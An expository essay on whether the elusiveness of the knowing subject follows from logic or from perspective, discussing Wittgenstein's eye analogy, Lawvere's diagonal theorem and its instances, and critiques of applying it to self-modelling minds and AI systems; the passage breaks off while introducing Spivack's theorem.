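# Is the elusiveness of the knowing subject a theorem of logic or a fact about perspective?

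## The eye, the visual field and four claims about the knower

The knowing subject is whatever does the knowing, considered as the knower rather than as something known. Philosophers have often called it elusive. A person who searches for it among the things they know will find a body, moods, memories and sensations, but not the one doing the searching. Some writers think logic explains this and hope to prove it by a diagonal argument, a kind of proof that takes any suitable table and constructs a row the table lacks. Others think every creature with a point of view is in this position, much as the view from the top of a tower leaves out the tower.

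### The passage in the Tractatus

Most readers meet the comparison between the knower and the eye in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1922), a short book of numbered remarks about what language can express. In remark 5.631 Wittgenstein denies that there is a "thinking, presenting subject". To make the point, he imagines writing a book called "The world as I found it". He would have to report on his body and on which parts of it obey his will and which do not. The subject is the one thing he could not mention. In remark 5.632 he concludes that the subject is not part of the world but a limit of it.

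In remark 5.633, Wittgenstein asks where in the world anyone could notice such a subject. An imagined opponent answers that the case is just like that of the eye and the visual field. Wittgenstein replies that you do not really see the eye, and that nothing in the visual field lets you conclude that an eye sees it. Remark 5.6331 adds a drawing of a form that the visual field does not have. The philosopher Duncan Richter (2007), in his online notes on the book, describes the printed drawing as the outline of an egg with a small circle inside the sharp end, labelled "Eye". He comments that the eye and the field do not belong to the same space.

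Editors of the *Tractatus* may have printed the wrong drawing of the eye and its visual field. Luciano Bazzocchi, who has edited the book, points to sketches in Wittgenstein's corrections to the English translation and in a letter of 23 April 1922 to C. K. Ogden, his English editor. In these sketches the eye is at the origin of the field, not inside it. In *The Eye and the Visual Field* (2022), Alberto Voltolini thinks the argument holds with either drawing, because both give the field a definite oval border, which is the real mistake. Nobody sees an edge to their own visual field, since seeing an edge would require seeing something beyond it.

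Voltolini also sets out the reasoning. If one could see the eye, either within the visual field or at its origin, the field would have roughly the form in the drawing. It does not have that form, so one cannot see the eye in either place, and the eye is not part of the content of visual experience. The subject stands to the world as the eye stands to the field. So the subject is not in the world, either as a part of it or as its origin, and it is not one of the things in the world that could have been otherwise.

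The move from eyes to knowers rests on comparing the subject to the eye, and scholars disagree about whether Wittgenstein accepted that comparison. Voltolini reads him as conceding it. David Weiner, whom Richter quotes, thinks the "you" in remark 5.633 is the German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer, who had used both the eye and the limit as images of the subject. On Weiner's reading, Wittgenstein keeps the limit because it captures a real logical necessity, and drops the eye because it suggests an empirical necessity that does not exist. One of Richter's readers proposed, and Richter agreed, that the "you" is Wittgenstein's own earlier self, who wrote in June 1916 that he was in the world as his eye was in its visual field.

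Wittgenstein's image of the eye came from Schopenhauer, who had observed that the eye sees everything but itself. Weiner, in *The Ill-Will Against Time*, traces Wittgenstein's whole conception of the subject to Schopenhauer's main work. Chon Tejedor, in *Normativity and Ethics in the Tractatus*, adds Bertrand Russell and the physicist Ernst Mach as influences.

Other philosophers described similar failures without comparing the knower to an eye. David Hume (1739), in *Of personal identity*, looked inward and always found some particular perception, such as heat or cold, love or hatred: "I never can catch myself at any time without a perception". Gilbert Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, argued that a person's commentary on their own actions always leaves out the act of commenting itself.

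### Four separate claims

The word "elusive" covers all of these failures, and it runs together at least four claims.

According to the missing-fact claim, there is some truth about the subject that the subject cannot know. A man who dies suddenly in his sleep cannot learn the hour of his death, although a doctor can work it out. But this example depends on how he happened to die, and a general claim about knowers requires a truth about itself that any knower must be unable to know.

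The uncaught-act claim is that an act of knowing is never among its own objects while it is under way. When a student in a lecture wonders whether she has been paying attention, she is wondering about the last few minutes of listening, not about the wondering itself, though a moment later she may notice that she had drifted into thinking about herself.

Wittgenstein's sentence about the field of sight is a version of the no-inference claim, that nothing in what a subject knows implies that there is a knower. Suppose someone lists what is on a kitchen table: a loaf, two cups, a knife. These things could be there with nobody in the house. The list's existence does imply that somebody wrote it, but that existence is not an item on the list. The claim must therefore specify which body of knowledge it is about, such as a visual field or an inventory. If it covered everything a subject knows, it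 would be false of anyone who knows that she exists.

The unmarked-origin claim is that a complete description of the world leaves open which knower is me. Similarly, a shopper can find every shop on a shopping centre's floor plan but, if the "you are here" arrow has fallen off, be unable to work out from the plan which way to walk. A. W. Moore (1987), in *On Saying and Showing*, isolates the point with a miniature language in which every sentence has the form "X is at (i, j)", where i and j are coordinates on the earth's surface. Its speakers can use it to say what is at any point on the grid but not where any point is, yet nobody could understand the language without being able to identify at least one point.

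Moore takes his other example from Wittgenstein. A description of everything in a person's visual field, in terms such as "left" and "right", cannot include the fact that the person sees it all from a particular point at the edge of the field, because stating that fact requires referring to something outside the field. Moore points out that in both examples a speaker with a richer language could state what was missing. Wittgenstein made the stronger claim that there are things no possible language can express.

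None of the four claims implies the others. The eye is the simplest illustration. With instruments, colleagues and a mirror, an eye surgeon can know the curvature of her own corneas, the pressure in each eye and every other fact about her eyes, even though they never appear directly in her visual field.

The student in the lecture is in a similar position. Her present act of wondering cannot be its own object, but she can think about it later, so nothing about her need stay hidden from her permanently. Ryle thought the same of his commentaries. Conversely, a mind that could observe each of its own acts as it performed them might still never learn the time of its death, if it died in its sleep.

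The no-inference claim can also hold without the unmarked-origin claim, and vice versa. A parish register might list everyone in a village and what each of them knows. It would imply that there are knowers, but a villager who had lost his memory could read all of it without finding out which entry was his. A floor plan with its arrow restored marks where a reader would stand, but nothing on it implies that anybody is reading. The shopper without an arrow can look up, see a shoe shop and know where he is. Philosophers dispute whether he has then learned a further fact or has only found his place among facts he already had.

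### What a logical result requires

A logical result is a conclusion about the subject that follows from premises every possible knower satisfies. Showing that elusiveness is a logical result first requires a valid proof, meaning that anyone who accepts the premises and denies the conclusion contradicts themselves. Failed searches for the subject don't prove it elusive in this sense, however many people report them. Hume only described what he found in his own mind, and he allowed, with some irony, that another person might perceive "something simple and continu'd" in their own and be as right as he was.

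The premises must also be true of every knower. People need a mirror to see their eyes because human eyes face outwards from a skull. Voltolini asks his readers to imagine a head with a sort of trunk that ends in another eye, which faces the head. Such a creature would see its own eyes, so an argument based on the layout of the human head holds only for heads like ours. The premises must hold for machines too. An AI system's architecture, including its memory, its inputs and its access to its own code and states, may differ from a person's far more than the body of Voltolini's creature does. If some AI system's architecture violates a premise, the proof does not cover every knower.

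The conclusion must also be about the subject, not something close to it. Voltolini's creature has two eyes, and neither sees itself directly, so "no eye directly sees itself" remains true. But that statement is about individual eyes, and the creature, which does the seeing, sees both of them. Similarly, a mathematician may prove that a certain table lacks a row, or that a certain formula has no proof in a certain system, but connecting the table or formula to a knower takes a separate argument.

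### Perspective and necessity

On the rival view, elusiveness is a perspectival fact, which holds relative to one point of view and can be known from another. The hole of a pinhole camera does not appear in the camera's own picture, but a second camera can photograph it. Writers who take this view think the case of the knower is no more mysterious. A woman may not find herself among the objects in front of her, but the person sitting opposite can easily find her.

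Voltolini's reading of Wittgenstein suggests that a fact about perspective can be necessary, not just an accident of position. In the *Philosophical Remarks*, written after he returned to philosophy in 1929, Wittgenstein again denied that visual space contains an eye belonging to him. He held that it does have a built-in asymmetry, with an above and a below, a right and a left. Voltolini takes this orientation to be an essential property of the field. Whatever anyone sees, they must see it from somewhere. The word "here" gives a simpler example. The place where I am standing is necessarily "here" for me, though a neighbour across the street can know all about that place while calling it "there".

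The necessity may itself be conditional. Wittgenstein remarked that he thinks of space as stretching out behind him because he can turn round and look, and that if he did not feel able to do this, his idea of space would be essentially different. Voltolini sums this up as "what is necessary is not necessarily necessary". A feature can be essential to the visual space of creatures made in a certain way, even though they could have been made differently.

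The subject's elusiveness could therefore be both a logical result and a perspectival fact. The first description concerns how one can establish the elusiveness and how many knowers it covers, while the second concerns who can know what the subject misses. For example, a proof might establish that every knower has a certain kind of blind spot, even though others could know what that knower misses.

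### What a self-model may be complete about

Arguments from logic and computing require a more precise concept than "knowing oneself". A self-model is a representation of a system that the system itself holds or uses. A woman's belief that she is bad with names is part of her self-model, and a phone's battery estimate is part of the phone's. Both models are partial. A complete self-model leaves out nothing of a stated kind, so "complete" has no definite meaning until someone states the kind.

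Three kinds matter most, and a chess computer has all of them. Its program is the set of instructions it follows, which may stay the same from day to day. Its present state is everything in its working memory at one instant, including the position on the board, the moves under comparison and the time left on the clock. If the computer keeps its self-model there too, the model is part of the state. Its future behaviour is every move it will make.

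A model can be complete in one of these respects and poor in another. An engineer can have the full program without knowing the machine's current position in the game, and a spectator can know the position without knowing the program. If the machine is deterministic, its program, its present state and the opponent's moves together fix its future behaviour, but working out that behaviour may take as long as watching the game.

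The missing-fact claim may accordingly mean that no system can hold its entire program, that no system can represent its whole state at the moment it is in that state, or that no system can foresee everything it will do. Philosophers who describe the elusive self seldom specify which they mean. Ryle's observation that his "today's self" slips out of every hold he tries to take of it is about a present state. His observation that nobody can prepare for their next thought is about future behaviour, and neither remark concerns a program.

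## Lawvere's theorem and the diagonal construction

Some writers who hope to prove the subject elusive appeal to a theorem about tables. The mathematician F. William Lawvere published it in 1969 to show that several famous arguments in logic share one short calculation. *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories* (Lawvere, 2006), a journal's reprint of the paper, includes a commentary by Lawvere on his aims. The calculation uses only the idea of a function, a rule that assigns one value to each item in a collection.

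### A table and its missing row

Three colleagues, Ana, Ben and Cleo, each write down which of the three they trust. In the table, 1 means the person on the left trusts the person at the top, and 0 means they do not.

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's list | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben's list | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cleo's list | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, shows whether each person trusts themselves: 1, 0, 0. Swapping 0 and 1 gives 0, 1, 1, the list of people who do not trust themselves. No row matches this list, because it differs from Ana's row in Ana's column, from Ben's in Ben's and from Cleo's in Cleo's. So nobody in the office trusts exactly the people there who do not trust themselves.

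For the general case, write f(c, t) for the value that description c assigns to item t. Descriptions are rows, items are columns, and the two share their labels, as the three names label both here. Let α be a function that turns values into values. A fixed point of α is a value that α leaves unchanged; the swap of 0 and 1 has none. Now define g(t) = α(f(t, t)), the diagonal with every entry altered by α. If α has no fixed point, g is not a row of the table:

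1. Suppose g were a row, and call it row c. Then g(t) = f(c, t) for every item t.
2. Since c is also the label of an item, put t = c. Then g(c) = f(c, c).
3. By the definition of g, g(c) = α(f(c, c)).
4. So f(c, c) = α(f(c, c)), which makes f(c, c) a fixed point of α.
5. But α has no fixed point, so g is not a row.

Adding the missing row does not complete the table. Suppose a fourth colleague, Dev, decides to trust exactly those who do not trust themselves. His entries for the other three are 0, 1, 1, but he cannot fill in the entry for himself without breaking his rule. If he writes 1, he trusts someone who trusts himself, and if he writes 0, he fails to trust someone who does not trust himself.

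The proof of Lawvere's theorem supports less than Noson Yanofsky's summary of its many instances, that "there will be trouble when things deal with their own properties". The summary comes from *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, which restates the theorem without category theory. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each list whether they trust each of the three, and each list is a row in a table. The table contains their answers about themselves, but no row reverses all three of those answers. Eight different lists are possible for three people, so any table of three lists must lack at least five, and the diagonal construction picks out one of them.

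### Lawvere's statement and its two readings

Lawvere's own version is that in any cartesian closed category, if some object A has a weakly point-surjective map to Y^A, then every map from Y to Y has a fixed point. The table gives a counterpart for each term.

A category consists of objects and the allowed maps between them. Sets with all functions form one category, and other categories allow only some functions, such as the continuous ones. A category is "Cartesian closed" if it has a one-element object and, for any A and Y, an object A × Y of pairs and an object Y^A that stands for the collection of allowed maps from A to Y. A point of A is a map from the one-element object to A, which in the category of sets is just a member of A.

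Here A holds the labels and Y the values. A map from A to Y^A takes each label to its row, which is a function from labels to values. The map is weakly point-surjective when, for every legitimate function from A to Y, some row agrees with it at every point of A.

The word "weakly" is there because two maps can agree at every point and still differ. Joaquim Reizi Higuchi (2026), in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, gives an example with three elements and a symmetry that swaps two of them and fixes the third. Maps must respect the symmetry, so the fixed element is the only point. Two maps can both send it to 0 and still differ on the other two elements. Lawvere's proof can ignore such differences because it compares g with its row at only one point.

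The theorem amounts to saying that these three statements cannot all be true:

- The table is itself a legitimate function of row and column, and every legitimate function from items to values has a row in it.
- α is a legitimate function.
- α has no fixed point.

The theorem guarantees that if the table is complete, every legitimate α has a fixed point, and the proof gives one, f(c, c). Its contrapositive sets a limit, because the table is incomplete if some legitimate α has no fixed point. Lawvere remarked that the diagonal argument is this contrapositive.

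For ordinary sets, Lawvere's theorem guarantees fixed points only in a trivial case. Higuchi proves that a table can represent every function from its items to its values only if there is exactly one possible value. With two or more values, some function sends each value to a different one. The guarantee becomes useful when fewer functions are allowed.

In one of Higuchi's examples, the items are sets of natural numbers, and each number encodes an instruction. The number 14 means "always output 4", and 98 means "output 7 once the input contains both 1 and 2". The set {14, 98} is thus a program that turns the input {1} into {4} and the input {1, 2} into {4, 7}. A function counts as legitimate if each output depends on only finitely many input numbers and a larger input never removes an output. Each such function has a set of instructions that computes it, so the table is complete and every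 legitimate function has a fixed point. For example, the function that adds 1 to each number in a set and then puts in 0 leaves the set of all natural numbers unchanged. The function that turns a set into its complement has no fixed point, but it is not legitimate, since a larger input removes outputs.

The guarantee doesn't require a complete table. Yanofsky and Higuchi both observe that the proof for a given α uses only the row that represents g. Dev could therefore escape his difficulty if the office allowed blanks. Let α swap 0 and 1 and leave a blank unchanged. If Dev leaves his own entry blank, his row represents g exactly, with the blank as the fixed point.

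Adding a third truth value does not avoid the contradiction if a legitimate function can turn that value into true or false. Yanofsky's example is the strong liar, a sentence stating that it is false or meaningless. He uses three values and a function α that turns true into false and turns both false and meaningless into true. Since α changes all three values, the contradiction remains.

### Cantor's theorem and the halting problem

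Georg Cantor published the diagonal argument in 1891. David Michael Roberts (2021) points out in *Substructural fixed-point theorems and the diagonal argument* that Cantor at first used sequences of the letters m and w, and exchanged the two letters, instead of using the decimal expansions found in most textbooks.

Cantor's theorem states that the members of a set cannot be matched with its subsets so that every subset gets a member. Suppose someone claims that the list S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on contains every set of natural numbers. Build a table with f(m, n) = 1 if n belongs to S_m and 0 otherwise, and let α swap 0 and 1. Then g(n) = α(f(n, n)) describes the set of numbers n that do not belong to S_n. If S₀ is the even numbers, S₁ the primes and S₂ the set {0, 1}, this set excludes 0 and includes 1 and 2. It differs from each S_n on whether n is a member, so it is not on the list. The same proof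 works for any set in place of the natural numbers. All functions between sets are legitimate and the swap has no fixed point, so the premise that fails is the completeness of the table.

In the halting problem, a different premise fails. Alan Turing settled the question of whether one program can tell, for every program and input, if the program will eventually stop. Programs are finite texts, so each can be given its own number. Let f(c, t) be the output of program number c on input t, or a blank if the program never stops. A function is legitimate if some program computes it, so every legitimate function has a row in the table. The table is also legitimate, because a single program can run any program on any input.

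The swap of 0 and 1 causes no difficulty here. One program takes a number t, runs program t on input t, and swaps the answer. Given its own number, it must first run itself on that number, so it never finishes. The entry is therefore blank, and the swap has a fixed point because it leaves a blank unchanged.

Let α turn a blank into 0 and any output into a blank. This α has no fixed point, so no program can compute g. But a program that solved the halting problem would make g easy to compute. We could check whether program t stops on input t, output 0 if it doesn't, and loop for ever if it does. So no program solves the halting problem. Higuchi derives the contradiction directly. If the solver outputs "will not stop" for this new program run on its own number, the program stops, and if it outputs "will stop", the program runs for ever. The table is complete and α has no fixed point, so α is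 not legitimate, because no program can exchange stopping with running for ever.

The blanks make this complete table possible. Higuchi also proves that a computable table with an answer in every cell cannot have a row for every yes-or-no function that a program can compute on all inputs. The halting theorem rules out only a method that is right about every program and every input, so it doesn't prevent anyone from working out whether a particular program stops.

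### Does the argument need self-reference?

The diagonal is a convenient choice of entries to alter, but other choices work too. In Yanofsky's generalization, a function β assigns a row to each item so that every row is assigned to at least one item. The new function is g(t) = α(f(β(t), t)). If g were row c, some item t would have β(t) = c. At that item, f(c, t) = g(t) = α(f(c, t)), so α would again have a fixed point.

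In the office, we can pair Ana with Cleo's list, Ben with Ana's and Cleo with Ben's. Cleo trusts Ana, Ana does not trust Ben, and Ben trusts Cleo, so the entries are 1, 0, 1. Swapping 0s and 1s gives 0, 1, 0, a list with only Ben on it. Nobody wrote that list, and we found it without asking whether anyone trusts themselves.

Yanofsky asks whether theorems of this kind should be called diagonalization theorems and whether self-reference plays a role in them. He also asks whether his version destroys Bertrand Russell's vicious-circle principle, which traces the paradoxes to definitions that refer to a totality containing the thing defined. He leaves all three questions open.

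The example suggests a partial answer to the question about self-reference. If each list were labeled with the name of the colleague paired with it, the altered entries would lie on the diagonal, though the lists' contents would be the same. The proof requires the new row to disagree with each description on at least one item. Whether that item is the description itself, or its author, depends on what the labels stand for. In *Recasting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as Gödelian Incomputability* (2025), Ori Livson and Mikhail Prokopenko define diagonalization as applying an expression to its own encoding, such as feeding a program its own source code. They call this self-referential insofar as the encoding refers to the expression it came from.

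Karimi and Salehi (2013), in *Diagonalizing by Fixed-Points*, fit Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes into the same scheme. Their table has a 1 in row m, column n if every prime factor of n! + 1 is less than m, and a 0 otherwise, where n! is the product of the numbers from 1 to n. Every diagonal entry is 0, because no number from 2 to n divides n! + 1. Swapping 0s and 1s turns the diagonal into a sequence of 1s, which by the theorem cannot be a row of the table. If all primes were less than some number p, row p would consist entirely of 1s, so there is no such p. The proof doesn't seem to involve prime numbers referring to themselves, even though it fits the scheme.

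Karimi and Salehi also discuss Stephen Yablo's paradox, an infinite sequence of sentences, each of which states that all the later ones are untrue. If any sentence were true, all the later ones would be untrue. But the next sentence would also be true, since all the sentences after it would be untrue. This is a contradiction, so no sentence is true. It follows that all the sentences after the first are untrue, which makes the first one true. No sentence in the sequence refers to itself. They turn the paradox into a theorem of temporal logic and prove it with the diagonal scheme.

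Some proofs of Cantor's theorem do not alter entries. Salehi (2025), in *A Non-Constructive Proof of Cantor's Theorem*, divides an infinite set into finite blocks. A block of three members has three rows and eight possible patterns of 0s and 1s, so at least one pattern is missing within the block. Joining one missing pattern from each block gives a subset that no row matches. With one-member blocks, this subset is Cantor's diagonal set, since each block has exactly one missing pattern. With larger blocks, the proof shows that a missing subset exists without identifying one.

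In other settings, self-reference makes the difference. In *The gate of self-address*, Platon Sifnaios (2026) considers systems of n feedback equations in two-valued variables. Such a system has at most 2ⁿ states, so it eventually repeats itself, and a checker can work out whether it will ever produce a certain signal. Sifnaios then adds an instruction that lets a system look up the checker's verdict on itself. A system can now signal exactly when the verdict is that it will not, so any checker must either get this system wrong or give no verdict on it. If systems may consult only verdicts from an earlier round, every round is computable, but the verdict on this system alternates for ever.

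### How little the proof requires

Lawvere's theorem requires much less structure than his statement of it assumes. He noted in the original paper that it needs only pairs of objects, not the function object Y^A. Roberts shows that the proof also never uses the maps that recover one member of a pair.

His example concerns functions that never send infinitely many inputs to the same output. Recovering the first member of a pair is not such a function, since infinitely many pairs begin with the same number, but copying a number to form the pair (a, a) is. So for any table of numbers F with this property, the function F(a, a) + 1 also has it and is not a row of the table. Copying is essential because the proof uses the same label for both a row and a column.

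Exact representation is essential too. In *Lawvere's fixed point theorem*, an entry in nLab, an online encyclopaedia of category theory, the values are the points of a circle and the items are the natural numbers, so a function from items to values is an endless sequence of points on the circle. A table with numbered rows can approximate every such sequence, meaning that for any sequence, any finite number of places and any margin of error, some row matches the sequence at those places within that margin. The table still lacks the diagonal sequence turned by a quarter, because a quarter turn of the circle has no fixed point. But its rows approximate even that sequence as closely as we like at any finite number of places.

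Sifnaios explains that, in arguments about programs, Lawvere's theorem covers only transformations that depend on what a program does, not on how its text is written. The theorem does not apply to a checker that rejects every program whose number is even, since two programs with the same behaviour can have numbers of different kinds. Arguments about such checkers fall under the second recursion theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene, which concerns program texts.

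Computers have checked versions of the theorem. *Four Paradoxes and a Proof Assistant* (2026) describes a proof that uses Lawvere's argument to derive a contradiction known as Reynolds's paradox. The proof is written in Coq, a system that checks every step. The final theorem takes fewer than ten lines, but constructing the table beforehand takes much longer. Higuchi cautions that checking the general theorem does not verify its applications, each of which has its own assumptions.

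### Gödel, Tarski and Lawvere's complaint

Lawvere wrote in his commentary that the paper originally aimed "to demystify the incompleteness theorem of Gödel" and Alfred Tarski's theory of truth. Kurt Gödel had shown that a consistent theory of arithmetic leaves some sentences neither proved nor refuted, and Tarski had shown that such a theory cannot define truth for its own sentences.

Tarski's result follows if we number every formula with one gap, such as "x is even". Row c, column t of the table contains the sentence we get by putting t into the gap in formula c. Two sentences count as the same value if the theory proves them equivalent. We take α to be "not". In a consistent theory no sentence is provably equivalent to its own negation, so α has no fixed point. Every formula has a row, so the premise that fails is that some formula of the theory expresses the table. If the theory could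 define truth for its own sentences, it could express the table by stating that the sentence formed from c and t is true. So it cannot define truth for its own sentences.

Gödel's result takes one more step. The theory does have a formula for "x is the number of a provable sentence", because checking a proof is mechanical. If the theory proved or refuted every sentence, that formula would define truth, which Tarski's result rules out. So a consistent theory of this kind leaves some sentence undecided. Lawvere thought that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, on whether a theory can prove its own consistency, might need more than this argument.

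Higuchi points out that two provably equivalent formulas can have different code numbers, so the statement "this formula has number n" may be true of one and false of the other, although equivalent sentences count as the same value in the table. Yanofsky's version of the table uses classes of equivalent formulas as its rows and columns. Higuchi avoids the difficulty by working with the numbers themselves.

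Lawvere wrote at the end of his commentary that scientists had always suspected "extra-mathematical publicity movements" around such results of hiding "an agenda for re-establishing belief as a substitute for science". He thought that organized attempts to use Gödel's work for that agenda had become explicit by the centenary of Gödel's birth. According to nLab, he said the same in a 2007 interview when asked about the publicity around the incompleteness theorem.

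He named no one, and his complaint is about motives, so it does not show that any particular application is mistaken. Higuchi offers a more useful test, which requires anyone applying the theorem to identify the table and justify the claim that the required functions have rows in it. For a claim about a knower, that means saying what the rows and columns are and why the knower should be able to form the altered diagonal.

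## Attempts to apply the theorem to a self-modelling system

Several writers have used Lawvere's theorem, or an argument close to it, to draw conclusions about minds, observers and machines that model themselves. Each gives the rows, columns and values of the table a different meaning. Most of the difficulty lies in saying what the missing row stands for, rather than in the calculation.

### Properties and the words for them

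Yanofsky interprets the theorem most broadly. He uses the same things as both the items and the descriptions, and truth values or properties as the values. He concludes that if there are at least two values, the things cannot "describe" their own properties.

One of his examples uses English adjectives. "Short" and "polysyllabic" describe themselves, but "long" and "monosyllabic" do not. The adjectives label both the rows and the columns of a table, which has a 1 wherever the row's adjective describes the column's and a 0 elsewhere. Swapping 0 and 1 along the diagonal picks out the adjectives that do not describe themselves. By the theorem, no adjective in the table describes exactly these. If someone coins the word "heterological" to describe them and adds it to the table, it describes itself if and only if it does not.

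Yet the phrase "adjectives that do not describe themselves" picks out the right adjectives from the original table, and anyone with a dictionary could sort them. The phrase causes no contradiction because it is not an entry in the table. So the proof shows that no single adjective in the table describes exactly these adjectives, not that they have a property nobody can describe in English.

In *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (2016), the physicist Karl Svozil applies the same scheme to a system that inspects itself. Measurements are both the rows and the columns, and their outcomes are the values. In place of the swap he uses a "disturbance function" that turns every outcome into a different one, which expresses his assumption that measuring a property always changes it. The altered diagonal is not a row, and he concludes that self-inspection has a limit.

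This proof doesn't need the assumption that measuring disturbs what is measured. If there are two or more possible outcomes, some function changes every one of them, so the table would lack a row even if measuring disturbed nothing. Real disturbances also don't always change the outcome. A cold thermometer cools a cup of tea slightly, but one that is already at the tea's temperature leaves the tea as it was. The diagonal entries also require performing a measurement on a measurement, and Svozil doesn't explain what that means.

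Svozil's physical argument does not depend on the diagonal argument. He suggests that in classical physics an observer could make the disturbance as small as they liked, as when a very light pendulum is used to observe a very heavy one coupled to it. In quantum mechanics, observer and object must exchange at least one quantum, so some disturbance always remains. That is a reason to expect limits on self-measurement, but it comes from quantum physics, and the diagonal argument would be the same for large and small disturbances. Svozil also proves that a system capable of universal computation can contain a complete description of itself, so he does not think that all self-description fails.

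### Predicting every measurement

Szangolies (2018), in *Epistemic Horizons and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics*, uses the theorem to explain why quantum mechanics restricts what an observer can learn about a system. He constructs a table whose columns are the numbered possible states of a physical system. Each row is a program that computes the outcome of one yes-or-no measurement for every state, and each entry is 1 or 0. Swapping the values along the diagonal gives a measurement that no program computes. Szangolies concludes that nobody can know enough about a system to calculate the outcomes of all further measurements.

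The altered diagonal is a list of 0s and 1s, and it counts as a measurement only because Szangolies stipulates that every property has a measurement that determines whether the system has it. He takes a property to be any set of states. For example, the property of having less than a certain energy is the set of all states with energy below that amount.

This stipulation conflicts with his other assumptions even before the diagonal argument is applied. If a system has infinitely many states, there are more sets of states than there are programs, by Cantor's theorem. So it cannot be true both that every set of states has a measurement and that every measurement has a program. Szangolies keeps the first claim and gives up the second, but a reader could just as well keep the second. People carry out measurements by following finite instructions, and most infinite sets of states correspond to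 no instructions that anyone could follow. If a measurement is a rule that a computer could apply, then every measurement has a program. The only thing ruled out is a single program that covers all measurements and always gives an answer.

His later paper makes it easier to see what the argument needs. Szangolies (2020), in *Epistemic Horizons*, calls the completed table a universal prediction machine and illustrates it with a tossed coin, which has two states and one measurement. If we add the measurements for the remaining sets of states, there are four:

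| | Coin shows heads | Coin shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Is it heads? | 1 | 0 |
| Is it tails? | 0 | 1 |
| Is it either? | 1 | 1 |
| Is it neither? | 0 | 0 |

Every set of states has a row, as stipulated, and the table predicts every outcome. Flipping the diagonal entries of the top two rows gives 0, 0, which is the bottom row. There is no contradiction because the table has more rows than columns, so the diagonal crosses only half of the rows.

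For infinitely many states, the 2020 paper relies on building new measurements from old ones with logical operations such as "and", "or" and "not", but finite combinations are not enough. For example, we can number the states and allow only measurements of whether the state's number is on some finite list, or whether it is off some finite list. Combining these with "and", "or" and "not" always gives another measurement of one of these two kinds, and one program can compute all their results. The altered diagonal depends on infinitely many measurements at once and is not in the collection.

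Szangolies also describes the argument as a circle, since we can define a measurement by the states that pass it and a state by the measurements it passes. The coin has the same harmless circle. Heads is the state in which the answer to "is it heads?" is yes, and that question is the one answered yes only in that state.

If the altered diagonal were row n, the outcome for the system in state n would be 1 if and only if it was 0. Szangolies infers that in state n the system neither has nor lacks the property, much like a quantum superposition, in which a property has no definite value. He argues that because a measurement must still have some outcome, measuring must move the system out of that state, as quantum measurements do.

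However, the proof shows that the altered diagonal has no row, so it picks out no number n and no state. He himself defines a property as a set of states, and each state either belongs to the set or does not. There is also no single outcome that every program gets wrong, because either "always output 0" or "always output 1" gets it right. The diagonal argument shows that each program goes wrong somewhere, but different programs can go wrong in different places.

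Another argument in the 2018 paper is about sequences of measurements on a system that stays in one state. The columns are now positions in the sequence, and the conclusion is that for every state there are sequences of measurements whose outcomes no program can produce. This is true, but it holds even for a coin lying heads up. Asking "is it heads?" gives 1 and asking "is it tails?" gives 0, so choosing between the questions in a pattern that no program could generate would give answers in that same pattern. Yet anyone who glanced at the coin could answer every question. Szangolies himself allows that a measurement whose outcome a program cannot produce in one sequence may be computable in another.

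He thinks quantum mechanics escapes the contradiction for two reasons. First, the proof uses the label n for both a row and a column, and he compares this to making an identical copy of a system, which quantum theory does not allow in general. Second, the proof needs a swap of 0 and 1 that has no fixed point, but the quantum version of the swap leaves an equal superposition of the two unchanged. The comparison with copying is doubtful because the proof copies only a number, and quantum theory allows the same number to be written down twice.

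Finally, Szangolies points out that a universal theory must describe observers as well as what they observe, but his table contains no knower. Its rows are programs for predicting the behaviour of some system, which need not be the predictor. If the argument worked, it would limit what anyone could know about anything, but it would not show that a subject is less able to know itself than to know a stone.

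### Awareness of awareness

Other writers start from the limited resources of any thinking system. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys theorems about what AI systems cannot do and adds its own result about self-awareness, labelled a proof sketch. It defines an agent as aware of something if the agent observes and predictively models that thing.

They argue that no process can be aware of itself. If it were, its awareness would be part of the process, so it would also have to be aware of that awareness, and so on without end. Every process uses at least some minimum amount of computing, and every agent has a limited amount, so no agent could complete the series. The proof is an infinite regress and has no table, and so no items, descriptions or values.

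The regress begins only if awareness of a process includes awareness of all its parts. That premise does not follow from the definition, and it fits badly with the remark in the same passage that the model is simpler than the process it models, since a simpler model leaves something out. For example, a phone program that estimates how long the battery will last must allow for the power it uses itself, and it can do this with a single figure based on past use. It observes and predicts its own consumption without needing a second program to model the estimating, a third to model the second, and so on.

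Even if awareness of awareness were necessary, it might not need a new process at each level. For example, the first line of a visitors' book might read "Every line in this book is in English." That line applies to itself, so no second line is needed to describe it.

Brcic and Yampolskiy use their proposition to derive a theorem that every agent has internal processes it is unaware of. They draw an arrow from each process to every process it is aware of. If some process has no arrow pointing to it, the agent is unaware of that process. Otherwise, the processes form at least one finite connected group. They count the group as a larger process, and by their proposition, that process cannot be aware of itself.

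This is partly right. If the arrows never form a loop, a finite agent must contain a process that no other process is aware of. Similarly, if only more senior people check work in an office, nobody checks the most senior person's. But if loops are possible, two processes can be aware of each other, as two clerks can check each other's work. The theorem then depends on counting the pair of processes as a further process and on the disputed proposition. Brcic and Yampolskiy leave open whether loops are possible.

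*From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (2010), on self-reference between several parties, suggests that Lawvere's theorem might help with this question, because weak point-surjectivity, the condition that every function has a matching row, carries over along chains of belief, in which one player has beliefs about another's. Suppose an agent's processes are both the rows and the columns of a table, and a 1 means that the row's process is aware of the column's. The condition then requires that, for every set of processes, some process is aware of exactly the members of that set. An agent with ten processes has 1,024 such sets but only ten processes to match them, so it fails the condition. Every finite agent fails for the same reason, whether or not any of its processes is aware of itself.

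### Spivack's theorem about self-models

*Representational Incompleteness*, an article by the technology entrepreneur Nova Spivack, presents a theorem about anything that has a model of itself. The self-model is a function s that takes two states of a system, a and a′, and gives a value s(a)(a′), which he describes as a representation of a′ from the perspective of a. The values may be of any kind. If s is written as a table, the states label both the rows and the columns. The theorem is that if a function f changes every value into a different one, then the function taking each a to f(s(a)(a)) is not a row of the table.

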